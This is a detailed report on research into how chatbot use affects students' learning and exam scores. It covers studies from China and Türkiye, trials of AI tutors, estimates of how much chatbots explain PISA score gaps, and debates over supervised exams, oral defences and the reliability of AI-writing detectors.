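This part of the study is weaker because students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to estimate the change from earlier scores on other exams. The largest figures also come from a small group of unusually early users, since few students in the county used AI before 2024. Across all users who took the exams in 2025, the estimated loss was about 7%.

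The 20% loss appeared in the monthly exams within six months, and only the entrance exam losses took two years. Some accounts of the study confuse the two. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, begins by saying that the 20% loss takes two years to emerge fully.

The 24% and 18% losses apply only to the early users. The researchers estimate that AI had lowered the average monthly exam score across all students in the county by 9.9% by June 2025. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an online essay by a critic of AI in schools, wrongly treats the 24% and 18% losses as falls in overall student performance.

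#### Whether the study rules out selection

The design deals well with the simplest selection problem, that weaker students could be more likely to use AI. Before they started using AI, future users scored about 0.2% higher than students who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. The groups also had similar family backgrounds. The strongest third of students were slightly more likely than the weakest third to start using AI, and tended to start two or three months earlier.

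The study's design cannot rule out that something else changed when students started using AI and lowered their scores. For example, a student who loses interest in school might turn to a chatbot and stop revising at the same time. However, the researchers found only five non-users whose average dropped by more than 20% over six months. A sudden loss of interest alone therefore seems unlikely to explain so many drops this large among AI users, though it could have contributed to some.

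Another weakness is that students reported their starting dates in June 2025, up to three years after they began using AI. Teachers asked them to check when they had registered for each tool, but nobody verified that they did. Students whose marks had slumped might also have remembered starting to use AI at that time, which would make the two look more closely linked than they were. But errors in the dates cannot easily explain why homework, which a digital platform timed automatically, suddenly became quicker and better in the same months.

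Other results support the view that AI use caused the losses. The losses were similar in exams that used the same paper across the county, so how individual teachers set their exams can't fully explain them. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who reported at least five hours lost about 30%. Heavier users may differ in other ways, but one would expect losses to increase with use if AI caused them.

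The size of the effect is harder to accept, because users saved less than three hours of homework a week, about 5% to 6% of their total study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an especially effective way to learn and that students probably used AI for other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the losses should be this large. Researchers need to repeat the study elsewhere before anyone relies on its exact figures.

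#### Which users lost ground

The losses came mainly from students who finished their homework unusually quickly. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less than 50 minutes per assignment, faster than almost any non-user, and half took less than 45 minutes. These students had high homework scores and very low exam scores, as one would expect if the AI was doing the homework.

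*The 50 Percent Problem* says that half of all students had fully handed over their homework to AI. The true figure must be lower, because the study's 50% refers only to established AI users. A fifth of students had not started using AI at all, and many of the others had only just begun using it.

Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework did about as well in exams as non-users who took as long. Their homework scores were higher, so they were probably using AI for at least some of the work. According to the essay, The Economist took this to mean that AI can help students who use it intelligently. The essay's objection is that hardly any users kept up long homework times, and it quotes Strömberg as saying that only four of the established users ever spent more than 65 minutes.

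Both sides claim more than the data support. Similar exam scores suggest that some students used AI without losing much, but they are not evidence of a benefit. It is unclear whether these students used it better, cared more about learning or had stricter parents, so making other students spend longer on homework might not restore their scores.

The estimated loss five months after students started using chatbots also shrank, from about 25% when measured in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Students and teachers may have adapted, although the tools changed too.

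### Scores with a chatbot and scores without one

Several of these studies measured both students' homework or practice and their exam results, and the two often differ. Homework improved in China and practice improved in Türkiye, but exam scores fell in both. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), groups of university students got access to an AI mathematics tutor at different times. Each group's homework improved once it had access, but its exam results did not.

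Better work with a chatbot is not evidence of learning, but it isn't evidence of harm either, since the Middlebury students improved in both their work and their learning. Among the Chinese AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores tended to do worse in exams, so teachers can no longer rely on homework marks to identify who is struggling.

FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports similar concerns about *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that found signs that students were skipping the thinking in mathematics word problems. FutureEd adds that no single study can settle how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much harm it does.

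### Meta-analyses

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into one estimate, have caused confusion on this question, though they usually give a more reliable answer. The best-known one, published by Springer Nature in 2025, combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.867 of a standard deviation, but the publisher retracted it in 2026.

Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) reports that two critics, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic, had questioned which studies the retracted meta-analysis included, how many there were and how much weight each one got. They also argued that it overstated the effects. The retraction notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in its conclusions. The paper had already reached a wide audience by then. Ben Williamson of the University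 of Edinburgh, quoted in Futurism's *Lesson Unlearned*, said many people on social media had treated it as some of the first "gold standard evidence" that ChatGPT helps learners.

The retraction does not show that chatbots harm learning. Answering that question requires better studies, and few exist. *The 50 Percent Problem* cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which could establish cause and effect. The National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* warns that such studies vary enormously in quality.

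Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between studies that used GPT-3.5 and those that used GPT-4, which is a reason not to dismiss older trials just because of the model they used. But the meta-analysis covers university students, and both models are now old.

Contractor and Reyes's average of 14 trials is more useful for judging unaided learning, because every trial tested students without AI. The average effect was small and positive, but it can't be used to predict what happens when teenagers use ordinary chatbots for homework, since few of the trials studied that.

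### The results side by side

The table gives the main results for ordinary AI tools. SD stands for standard deviation, and a positive figure means students who had used AI did better.

| Study | Design and sample | Length | Unaided outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Randomised trial, 839 high school students in the analysis | Four 90-minute sessions | −0.19 SD |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Randomised trial, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 | Ten sessions | −0.05 SD at first, +0.41 SD a week later (neither clear) |
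| Contractor and Reyes | Randomised trial, 211 university students | One 35-minute task | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD a week later |
| Franco and colleagues | Randomised trial, 572 university students | One session | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |
| Bassner and colleagues | Randomised trial, 275 university students in the analysis | One 90-minute exercise | −0.01 SD (no clear difference) |
| Gan and colleagues | Randomised trial, 110 medical students | One week | +0.40 SD |
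| Strömberg and colleagues | Long-term comparison, 26,811 secondary school students | Up to three school years | −0.84 SD in mathematics, −1.4 SD for the average of all subjects |

The studies with the strongest designs were short, and the only long study did not assign AI use at random. No randomised trial has yet followed 15-year-olds who use an ordinary chatbot for homework over a school year.

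### How much of the PISA gap could be causal

The Turkish trial shows that a chatbot which gives answers can lower teenagers' scores on an unaided test. The Chinese study suggests that this also happens when students use chatbots for everyday schoolwork. Together they make it reasonable to think chatbots cause part of the PISA gap. They cannot show how large that part is, because neither study used the PISA test or sampled students across OECD countries.

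Rough calculations can indicate how large any effect might be. The first two assume that students used chatbots for two and a half years, the maximum, during which a typical student gains about 50 points.

| Assumption | Effect on a user's PISA science score |
|---|---|
| Users learn 17% less science, the loss in the Turkish exam | About 9 points lower |
| Users learn 22% less science, the loss in mathematics in China | About 11 points lower |
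| Chatbots caused the whole fall in average science scores since 2022 | About 3 to 10 points lower |
| The Chinese loss of 0.84 of a standard deviation applies in full | About 84 points lower |

The first two figures are probably too high. They are calculated as if students lost the same percentage of everything they learn as they lost in exam marks. But students also learn science in lessons, and most had used chatbots for less than two and a half years. The third figure is the 3-point fall in the OECD average divided by the share of students who count as users (29% to 86%). It would be too low if something else had raised scores over the same period.

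The last figure is three times the 28-point gap between non-users and students who draft with a chatbot every day. If chatbots had lowered scores that much in OECD countries, users would be much further behind, unless they would have been far ahead of non-users without chatbots. More likely, the Chinese result does not fully apply to OECD countries. Monthly exams mostly test what students have just been taught, while PISA draws on years of learning.

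An effect of up to about 10 points, or at most half of the 20-point gap, therefore seems most plausible. The effect could still be zero, given the trials that found no loss. It could also be larger if daily users' other advantages hide some of the harm.

In China, students who used AI the least lost the least, but in PISA, rare users score lower than weekly users. At least part of the PISA pattern must therefore come from differences between the students.

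## Whether chatbots designed to teach give better results

The tutoring version of the chatbot in the Turkish trial avoided the harm to exam scores, but its users did no better than students without AI. A school considering paying for an AI tutor also needs to know whether one can help students learn more.

### How an AI tutor works

Most AI tutors run on the same kind of model as ChatGPT. Some developers fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good teaching. Others leave it unchanged and give it standing instructions, for example to withhold the answer, give one hint at a time and ask students to explain their reasoning.

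Many AI tutors also rely on material from teachers. In a British trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), the software sent the model each mathematics question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. The physicist Gregory Kestin gave an AI tutor at Harvard the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to the American public broadcaster KQED. With notes like these, a tutor can respond to the student's specific mistake.

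Other designs limit how much help students get. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a trial with 33 master's students in which an AI coach allowed 25 hints and 15 minutes of AI use per session. Students also had to label any code that came from the AI and write a short reflection at the end. A tutor can also choose what a student practises next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a programming course for 1,047 high school students in Taipei. Both groups had the same tutor chatbot and differed only in the order of their problems, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped.

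An invented example shows the difference between a tutor and an ordinary chatbot. For homework, Leila has to work out whether a block with a mass of 240 grams and a volume of 300 cubic centimetres will float in water. She pastes the question into an ordinary chatbot. It replies that density is mass divided by volume, that 240 ÷ 300 is 0.8 grams per cubic centimetre, and that the block floats because water is denser, at 1 gram per cubic centimetre. Leila copies this down and moves on.

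If Leila pastes the same question into an AI tutor, it asks what she would need to know about the block to compare it with water. She answers "density", divides 300 by 240, gets 1.25 and decides the block sinks. The teacher's notes list this mistake, so the tutor asks what units her answer is in. She realises she has calculated cubic centimetres per gram, divides 240 by 300 instead and gets 0.8. The tutor then asks whether half the block would float too, to check that she understands the idea and hasn't just corrected the sum.

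Leila could get similar help from an ordinary chatbot if she thought to ask for hints, but she could also ask for the answer at any time. The two kinds of tool have also become harder to distinguish, because by September 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered learning modes within their general chatbots. Students can easily turn these modes on or off.

### The OECD's claim and the studies behind it

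The OECD (2026) argues in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026* that students produce better work with general-purpose AI tools, but that this advantage disappears or reverses in exams taken without them. But it says that tools designed or used with a teaching purpose "tend to show sustained improvements in learning".

In its opening chapter, the OECD bases the first half of the claim mainly on the Turkish trial. It also cites smaller studies of university students, including Fan and colleagues' experiment on revising essays. In another, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), 12% of students who had written an essay with ChatGPT could quote something from it within the hour, compared with 89% of those who had written alone or with a search engine.

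For tools designed to teach, the chapter gives three main examples:

| Study | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2024), United States | Tutor CoPilot, which advises human tutors during online lessons | Pass rates rose by 4 percentage points, and by 9 for pupils of the least experienced tutors |
| Kestin and colleagues (2025), United States | AI tutor for university physics | Students learned more than in class, in less time |
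| Huang and colleagues (2025), China | AI tool for reading, built around solving problems | Better reading and motivation than with the usual approach |

These examples are encouraging, but they don't establish the claim. Tutor CoPilot advises tutors and doesn't interact with pupils, so its success is weak evidence about chatbots that teach students directly. The chapter reports no later tests for any of the three to show whether the gains lasted, so "sustained" is hard to justify. It also states that the evidence "is limited and often lacks statistical power", meaning many of the studies are too small to give a clear answer.

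The Turkish trial supports only part of the claim, since even the tutoring version did not raise exam scores. The chapter acknowledges this and suggests that some tools sold as educational may underperform. Cormann is less careful in his editorial at the front of the report. He describes the practice gains with both versions, then says students did 17% worse once they lost access, as if this applied to both.

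The OECD's category of tools "used" with a teaching purpose is also very broad. It includes Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot that students in a Nigerian trial used under a teacher's guidance. If that trial counts as evidence that tools in this category give better results, then results depend on the lesson at least as much as on the software.

### Trials of AI tutors

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, which compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class at Harvard. In two consecutive weeks, the 194 students in an introductory physics course studied one topic at home with the tutor and another in class. Half started with the tutor and half with the class. In class, they worked on problems in groups with feedback from experienced teachers. The tutor used the same activities and encouraged students to try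 each problem before it gave the answer.

According to the OECD, students learned 0.63 standard deviations more with the tutor. The comparison was demanding because the other lessons used a style of teaching that usually beats lectures. But students took the test straight after each lesson, and two lessons provide little evidence about a whole course. The researchers see the tutor mainly as a way to introduce a topic, which would free "precious class time" for harder work, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). They built the tutor themselves but had no commercial interest in it.

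De Simone and colleagues (2025) at the World Bank ran the Nigerian trial with secondary school students in nine schools. For six weeks, some of them attended after-school English classes where they worked in pairs with Copilot while teachers showed them what to ask it. Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.24 of a standard deviation on an English test and 0.21 on the regular end-of-term school exam, both taken without AI. The exam result is especially useful because the researchers did not design that exam around their programme.

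Google's LearnLM Team (2026) ran a larger trial in ordinary mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose which of 48 classes would use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode in Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, those classes scored 0.26 of a standard deviation higher than the others on a test taken without AI.

The trial closest to PISA's subject and age group was in England, where Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) tested Medly, a commercial tutor for GCSE science, the course leading to national exams at 16. As described in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15, revised a biology, chemistry or physics topic they had already studied. They revised for half an hour a week for four weeks, one group with a Medly activity and the other using any other resource. The Medly group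 then averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on a new test, compared with 11.39 for the other group. The gain was about the same for disadvantaged pupils as for the rest.

Medly paid for the evaluation and supplied the schools, which already used its platform. The evaluators report no other connection with the company. The test also suited the product, since both focused on written answers to exam-style questions. An AI system marked the answers and the pupils' own teachers checked them, so the teachers may have known which pupils had used Medly.

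Of the 929 pupils who began the trial, 285 did not take the final test (33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group). This is a serious weakness, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain. To account for all of it, the missing Medly pupils would have had to score about 9 marks (more than one standard deviation) lower than those who stayed, while the missing control pupils did as well as those who stayed.

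In the British mathematics trial, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools used Eedi, an online learning platform, for about an hour a week. When pupils got a question wrong, one group received a written hint and the other chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching.

After help from LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66% of the time, compared with 61% after help from a human tutor and 56% after a written hint. LearnLM's lead over human tutors is uncertain (the margin of error runs from 1 point behind to 12 points ahead), but its lead over hints is much clearer. Google and Eedi, which ran the trial, both had a stake in the result.

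| Trial | Sample and length | Comparison | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 194 university students, two lessons | Class with group problem-solving | +0.63 SD |
| Nigeria | 759 secondary students, six weeks | No after-school programme | +0.24 SD in English, +0.21 SD in the school exam |
| Sierra Leone | 1,423 pupils in the analysis, eight weeks | Usual mathematics lessons | +0.26 SD |
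| Medly, England | 644 pupils in the analysis, four weeks | Equal time for ordinary revision | +0.33 SD |
| Eedi, United Kingdom | 165 pupils, seven weeks | Written hints | 10 percentage points more likely to answer the next topic's first question correctly |

Other trials have been less successful. Dai and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese 10th-graders AI feedback and hints on their physics homework for five weeks. Across two experiments, gains on the end-of-term exam ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 of a standard deviation, and none was statistically significant.

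### Direct comparisons with ordinary chatbots

None of the five trials in the table compares a tutor with an ordinary chatbot. The Medly trial may include a few such comparisons by accident, because its control pupils could revise with ChatGPT. To find out whether a chatbot's design matters, researchers have to give both groups AI and change only how it works or how students use it.

Contractor and Reyes identify six experiments of this kind. In all of them, students later took a test without AI:

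| Experiment | What the guided group had | Difference from ordinary chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutor that gave hints instead of answers | +0.18 SD |
| Hou and colleagues (2026) | A structured series of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Gallegos (2026) | Written advice on using AI | +0.22 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) | A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Bassner and colleagues | A tutor that gave hints | No clear difference |
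| Franco and colleagues | Written advice on using AI | No gain |

Guidance helped in four of the six studies, but only Bastani and Bassner tested a purpose-built tutor against an ordinary chatbot, and their results differ. In Bassner's trial at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), students who used Iris, a programming tutor, learned about as much as those who used ChatGPT or no AI. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* praises the "hint-based system" for balancing support with challenge, which may be a good reason to prefer Iris even without a gain in learning.

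One explanation for the difference is that Iris, unlike the tutor in Türkiye, had no loss to prevent, because ChatGPT did not reduce learning in Munich.

Withholding help does not always improve learning. Fischer and colleagues (2025) gave 334 university students in Berlin two textbook excerpts on economics. One group could use an AI tutor throughout, a second had to read alone for ten minutes first, and a third had only the textbook. The first group scored 0.34 of a standard deviation higher than the textbook-only group. The second scored 0.13 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Students meeting new material may benefit more from early explanations than from a period of struggle.

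The note-taking experiment is the most relevant to PISA's question about summarising. Kreijkes and colleagues gave secondary school pupils reading tasks, and those who had to take notes as well as use AI learned slightly more than those who only used AI. Teachers can require note-taking without buying any software.

Researchers also know less about why guidance works than these results might suggest. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such trials randomise which software students use, not how they think. The students in Türkiye who received hints probably did more of the reasoning themselves, but the trial did not measure this directly.

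### Other explanations for the gains

Extra teaching could explain much of the result in Nigeria. The control group did not attend the after-school classes, so students with Copilot also got more English practice, more attention from teachers and a partner to work with. In a fair test of the chatbot, the control group would have taken the same classes without it. Extra time may also have affected the results of the Eedi trial, because a conversation with a tutor takes longer than reading a hint.

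Extra study time can't explain every gain, however. The Harvard students spent less time with the tutor than in class. In Sierra Leone, the chatbot was part of normal lessons, and in England both groups were meant to have the same amount of revision time.

Adults were closely involved in most of the school trials. Eedi's human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before a pupil saw it. They approved 76% with no change or only a tiny one, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Their most common reason for editing a message was that LearnLM kept questioning pupils who already understood or had had enough. "Quite often the students just got frustrated," one tutor said. The trial therefore shows how LearnLM performs under a tutor's supervision, which a teenager using it at home would not have.

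*StudentBench* (2026) provides some evidence on tutors that work with less human help. Researchers randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance test for postgraduate courses, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring. The AI tutors planned the lessons, taught them and wrote the practice problems from fairly simple instructions. Students learned about as much from them as from human tutors, but this allowed for a difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation, which is more than the loss in the Turkish trial. People preparing for postgraduate study are also likely to be more motivated than the average 15-year-old.

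Motivation matters because a tutor only works if students use it. In these trials they had little choice. The Harvard tutor replaced a class, teachers in England set the Medly activities, and the Eedi chat opened automatically after a wrong answer. Medly pupils who answered more questions did better in the final test, by about 0.18 marks per question, but keener pupils would probably have done better anyway. Some teachers noticed that pupils differed in how willing they were to work through the steps instead of looking for a quick answer. If a school makes a tutor optional, the students who most need the practice may be the least likely to open it.

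Students who are required to use a tutoring chatbot can still open an ordinary one in another window. To prevent this, *AI literacy over tool design* barred students with the AI coach from using any other AI during sessions, a rule that would be hard to enforce at home.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that students could easily give to a chatbot with problems they could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. The study was not a randomised trial, but it shows how a well-designed learning tool could lose its value, even if the tool stays the same, once students can give its problems to a chatbot.

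It is also unclear how long the gains last. The longest trial in the table ran for eight weeks, and none of the five trials has results from months later. A gain on a recently practised topic may fade, so it would be wrong to convert Medly's gain of 0.33 of a standard deviation into 33 PISA points.

### What this means for everyday use

PISA asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT without separating tutors from other tools, so its results cannot show whether AI tutors work. The trials are not evidence that everyday chatbot use is harmless, because they tested something most students do not do.

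A Vodafone Foundation survey, which the OECD includes in its *Outlook*, shows how wide the difference is. In 2024, it asked 7,000 young people aged 12 to 17 in seven European countries how they used AI to learn outside school when no teacher had told them to:

| Use | Share of young people |
|---|---|
| Getting information | 56% |
| Having terms and concepts explained | 45% |
| Getting complete solutions to tasks | 31% |
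| Interactive content that guides them through learning | 29% |
| Planning their learning or tracking progress | 20% |

Students could choose more than one answer, so many of those who ask for explanations probably also ask for solutions. In Estonia, students most often said they used AI to get better marks, make schoolwork easier and save time. A tutor that withholds answers is a poor way to make schoolwork easier or save time, which is one reason to doubt that students would choose it over ChatGPT.

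PISA's category "to help me learn" comes closest to tutoring. Weekly users in that category score about the same as similar non-users. If they gained as much as pupils in the school trials, and the gains carried over to PISA, they should score 20 to 30 points higher. Weekly users might have scored lower without chatbots, but more likely their everyday use gives them less practice and guidance than a trial does, or the gains don't last.

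The trials provide even less evidence about drafting and summarising, the tasks for which non-users score higher. Most of the tutors taught mathematics, physics or programming, where a hint can lead to a single correct answer. The LearnLM Team warns that its results may not carry over to subjects that depend more on interpretation, such as history and literature. Medly gave pupils writing practice, but only in short science answers. A school that wants to replace chatbot-written essays with tutoring would be relying on evidence from quite different tasks.

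## How educators propose to change assessment

A chatbot tutor that withholds answers may help the students who use it, but their classmates can still hand in essays written by ChatGPT. In autumn 2026, exam regulators, universities and head teachers were arguing about how to assess students fairly when a chatbot can do the work.

### The calls for change

In the World Economic Forum's *How to teach kids in the age of AI* (29 September 2026), Conrad Hughes, head of the International School of Los Angeles, cites a "sharp decline" in PISA reading, mathematics and science scores as a reason to worry about students handing their thinking to technology. He wants more in-class tests, oral exams and debate, along with handwritten notes and mental arithmetic. He does not want schools simply to ban AI.

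PISA scores support this call less than Hughes suggests, because they were already falling before ChatGPT existed. Hughes does not mention the gap between chatbot users and non-users, which would have been more relevant but still would not show which kind of exam works best.

Education International also blamed AI for falling results, but it called for better funding, well-supported teachers and small classes. Class size affects assessment because a teacher with fewer students can spend longer questioning each one.

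Most proposals that followed in October and November started from a different problem: teachers cannot be sure who did the work.

- **Ofqual**, which regulates exams in England, was the most outspoken. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told a conference of school leaders that "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI is an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against 'undiscriminating' AI use in schools* (2026). A month later, in *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), Bauckham named coursework based on unsupervised extended writing as the greatest concern.
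- **Rose Luckin**, an emeritus professor at University College London, wants students to explain their reasoning aloud, defend a position and produce work in stages. Pozniak (2026), in *What's a good exam in the AI era?*, also quotes Alex Scharaschkin of the exam board AQA, who favours more spoken and simulation-based assessment.
- **The Office for Students**, which regulates England's universities, issued advice in November that The Guardian summarised as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, replied that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework.

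These proposals would make as much sense if PISA had never asked about chatbots.

### Why a good mark proves less than it did

In a hypothetical class of 100 students, 40 can write an A-grade essay alone. If everyone works alone, those 40 get an A. If half of the other 60 hand in A-grade chatbot essays, 70 students get an A, but only 40 of them (57%) could have earned it unaided.

In this example, the mark becomes less informative even though nobody's ability changes. It would also become less informative if chatbots helped students learn a little. Schools therefore don't need to know what causes the PISA gap before they change how they assess students.

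The likely effect of supervised tests depends on why PISA scores differ between students who use chatbots and those who don't. If chatbots reduce learning by replacing practice, supervised tests may give students a reason to do the practice themselves, and scores could rise. If the gap mostly reflects which students use chatbots, the tests would make grades more trustworthy but do little to raise PISA scores.

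Marks from unsupervised work used to be reasonable evidence of what students had learned. Jason Chan and Dahwi Ahn (2023) studied about 2,000 students at Iowa State University whose courses moved from supervised exams to unsupervised online ones when the pandemic began. Students who did well in the supervised exams tended to do well in the unsupervised ones, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Those exams took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released. But in the Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues, students' homework marks rose and their exam marks fell after they started using AI.

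In *Navigating the future of learning, teaching and assessment with Cambridge* (2026), a set of slides from a July conference, the exam board Cambridge International also asks whether the quality of a piece of writing is still as reliable a sign of the thinking behind it. It cites research by Zhai and colleagues (2024) for the point that cognitive offloading is a rational choice for students who care more about completing a task than learning from it. If that is right, telling students that they are cheating themselves will have limited effect as long as the completed task still earns the grade.

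### How often AI-written work goes unnoticed

In the best-known test, at the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted take-home exam answers written entirely by GPT-4 under the names of 33 invented psychology students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*). Some exams asked for short answers and others for essays. The markers did not know about the experiment.

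Markers raised no concern about 94% of the AI submissions. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a grade boundary higher than students' work, although students did better in the final-year module. The study covered one department and used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

School teachers do not seem to be better at spotting AI. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Johanna Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) showed teachers a mix of essays by secondary students and essays by ChatGPT. Experienced teachers recognised only 38% of the AI essays and wrongly attributed 27% of the students' essays to AI. These teachers did not know the students, however. A student's own teacher can compare an essay with what the student wrote in class.

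Bauckham describes teachers looking for an uncharacteristic style, a sudden jump in quality or an essay that is much longer than expected. These checks add to their workload, and they have to decide whether their suspicions are strong enough to report a student to the exam board. The method also works badly when a student has used a chatbot all year, because the teacher may have none of the student's own writing to compare with new work.

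People can learn to recognize AI-generated writing more accurately. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) asked five people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or by AI. Their majority verdict was wrong for only one article. However, no school can have five experts read every essay, and none of the articles were by teenagers.

Judging by official figures, universities also seem to miss most cases. The Guardian found about 5 proven cases of AI cheating for every 1,000 students at British universities in 2023–24. In a Higher Education Policy Institute survey the following winter, 18% of students said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. The figures cover different years, and some of those students may have had permission, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless many cases go unnoticed.

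### AI detectors and false accusations

AI detectors estimate whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. They can miss AI writing or flag a student's own work (a false positive). Adjusting a detector to reduce one error increases the other. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have used, has said it accepts missing about 15% of AI writing to keep false positives below 1%.

Early detectors of AI-written text were poor. OpenAI's own tool caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and the company withdrew it in July 2023. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese test-takers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but hardly any essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. This is probably because people writing in a second language use simpler and more predictable wording, which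 the detectors counted as a sign of AI.

The best AI detectors have improved a lot. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) and found that the most accurate made almost no errors on longer passages. Their texts included reviews, news articles and résumés but no school essays. A typical student essay is also harder to classify than a text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, because the student may have written half of it and had a chatbot polish the rest.

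Students can also disguise AI writing. When Mike Perkins and colleagues (2024) made simple edits to AI texts, such as adding spelling mistakes, the average accuracy of the detectors they tested fell from 39.5% to about 22%.

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations, because most essays may be honest. The table assumes 1,000 essays and a detector that catches 80% of those written by AI:

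| AI-written essays | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 200 | 5% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |

If an AI detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, an honest student who submits 30 essays has a 26% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming each essay carries an independent risk. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose natural style resembles AI writing.

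Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students waited months for a decision. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

Supporters of detectors reply that a flag should only start a conversation. That is a sensible rule, but the conversation must then settle who wrote the essay, which a student can rarely prove. In England, a student who does not disclose AI use in coursework can lose an entire GCSE or A level, according to Tes' *Ofqual: Using AI for coursework risks 'life-altering' penalties* (2026).

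### Supervised written exams

The simplest solution is to watch students while they write. They work in an exam hall or classroom, by hand or on a computer without internet access, and everyone answers the same questions in the same time. Pozniak describes handwritten, supervised exams as one of the most reliable ways to assess what students can do unaided.

Even when it is clear who wrote an answer, the grade may not be accurate. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2018) estimated how often candidates in England received the grade that the most senior examiners would have given. The figure was 96% for one mathematics qualification but 52% for one in English language and literature, although most of the other candidates were one grade out. Essay subjects rely most on coursework, so a move to exams would reduce uncertainty about authorship but leave uncertainty about marking. The marking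 problem is a weaker argument against exams because coursework essays are also hard to mark consistently.

The main objection to exams is that they leave out too much. In a two-hour exam, a student cannot carry out a month-long investigation or revise an essay after criticism. Time pressure also rewards speed, even when speed is not part of the skill being tested. And exams make many students anxious. In PISA's 2015 survey, about 55% of students in OECD countries said they felt very anxious before a test even if they had prepared well.

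Disabled students may know the material but be unable to show it in a timed handwritten exam, for example because they have dyslexia, a painful hand or an attention disorder. Exam boards offer extra time, rest breaks, readers and computers, but some families and schools are better than others at obtaining them. With a take-home essay, every student has flexible time without having to apply for it.

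One proposal is to have students do longer projects in class under supervision. England introduced this in many GCSE subjects from 2009 and called it "controlled assessment". A 2013 review by Ofqual found that it took up a lot of teaching time and that schools applied the controls inconsistently. The government's reforms then removed most of it. Schools that revive the idea will face the same problems, but they now have a stronger reason to accept them because students can use chatbots for unsupervised work.

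Exam halls are not completely secure either. Smart glasses can photograph a question and display an answer. Bauckham thinks Ofqual must act very quickly on such devices, according to *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating* (Kenney, 2026). He expects the ban on phones in schools to make the rules easier for invigilators to enforce.

Remote supervision is weaker still. The National Autonomous University of Mexico held its 2026 entrance exam online with remote monitoring, and the results contained an unusual number of high scores. High scores alone do not prove cheating, but the university did not trust them, and about 58,000 applicants had to take another test, according to InternetUA's *Усний захист і повторні іспити* (2026) ("Oral defence and repeat exams"), a Ukrainian round-up of exam problems.

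### Oral examination

In an oral exam, the teacher can follow up on a student's answers. Some oral exams test knowledge of a topic. In others, which universities call a viva or defence, the student answers questions about their own written work, such as why they chose a source or what would change if one result were different. A student who understands their essay can usually do this even if a chatbot helped write it, so a defence tests understanding more directly than authorship.

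Business schools are already returning to oral defences. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that deans are trying different assessments to prevent AI-induced "cognitive surrender".

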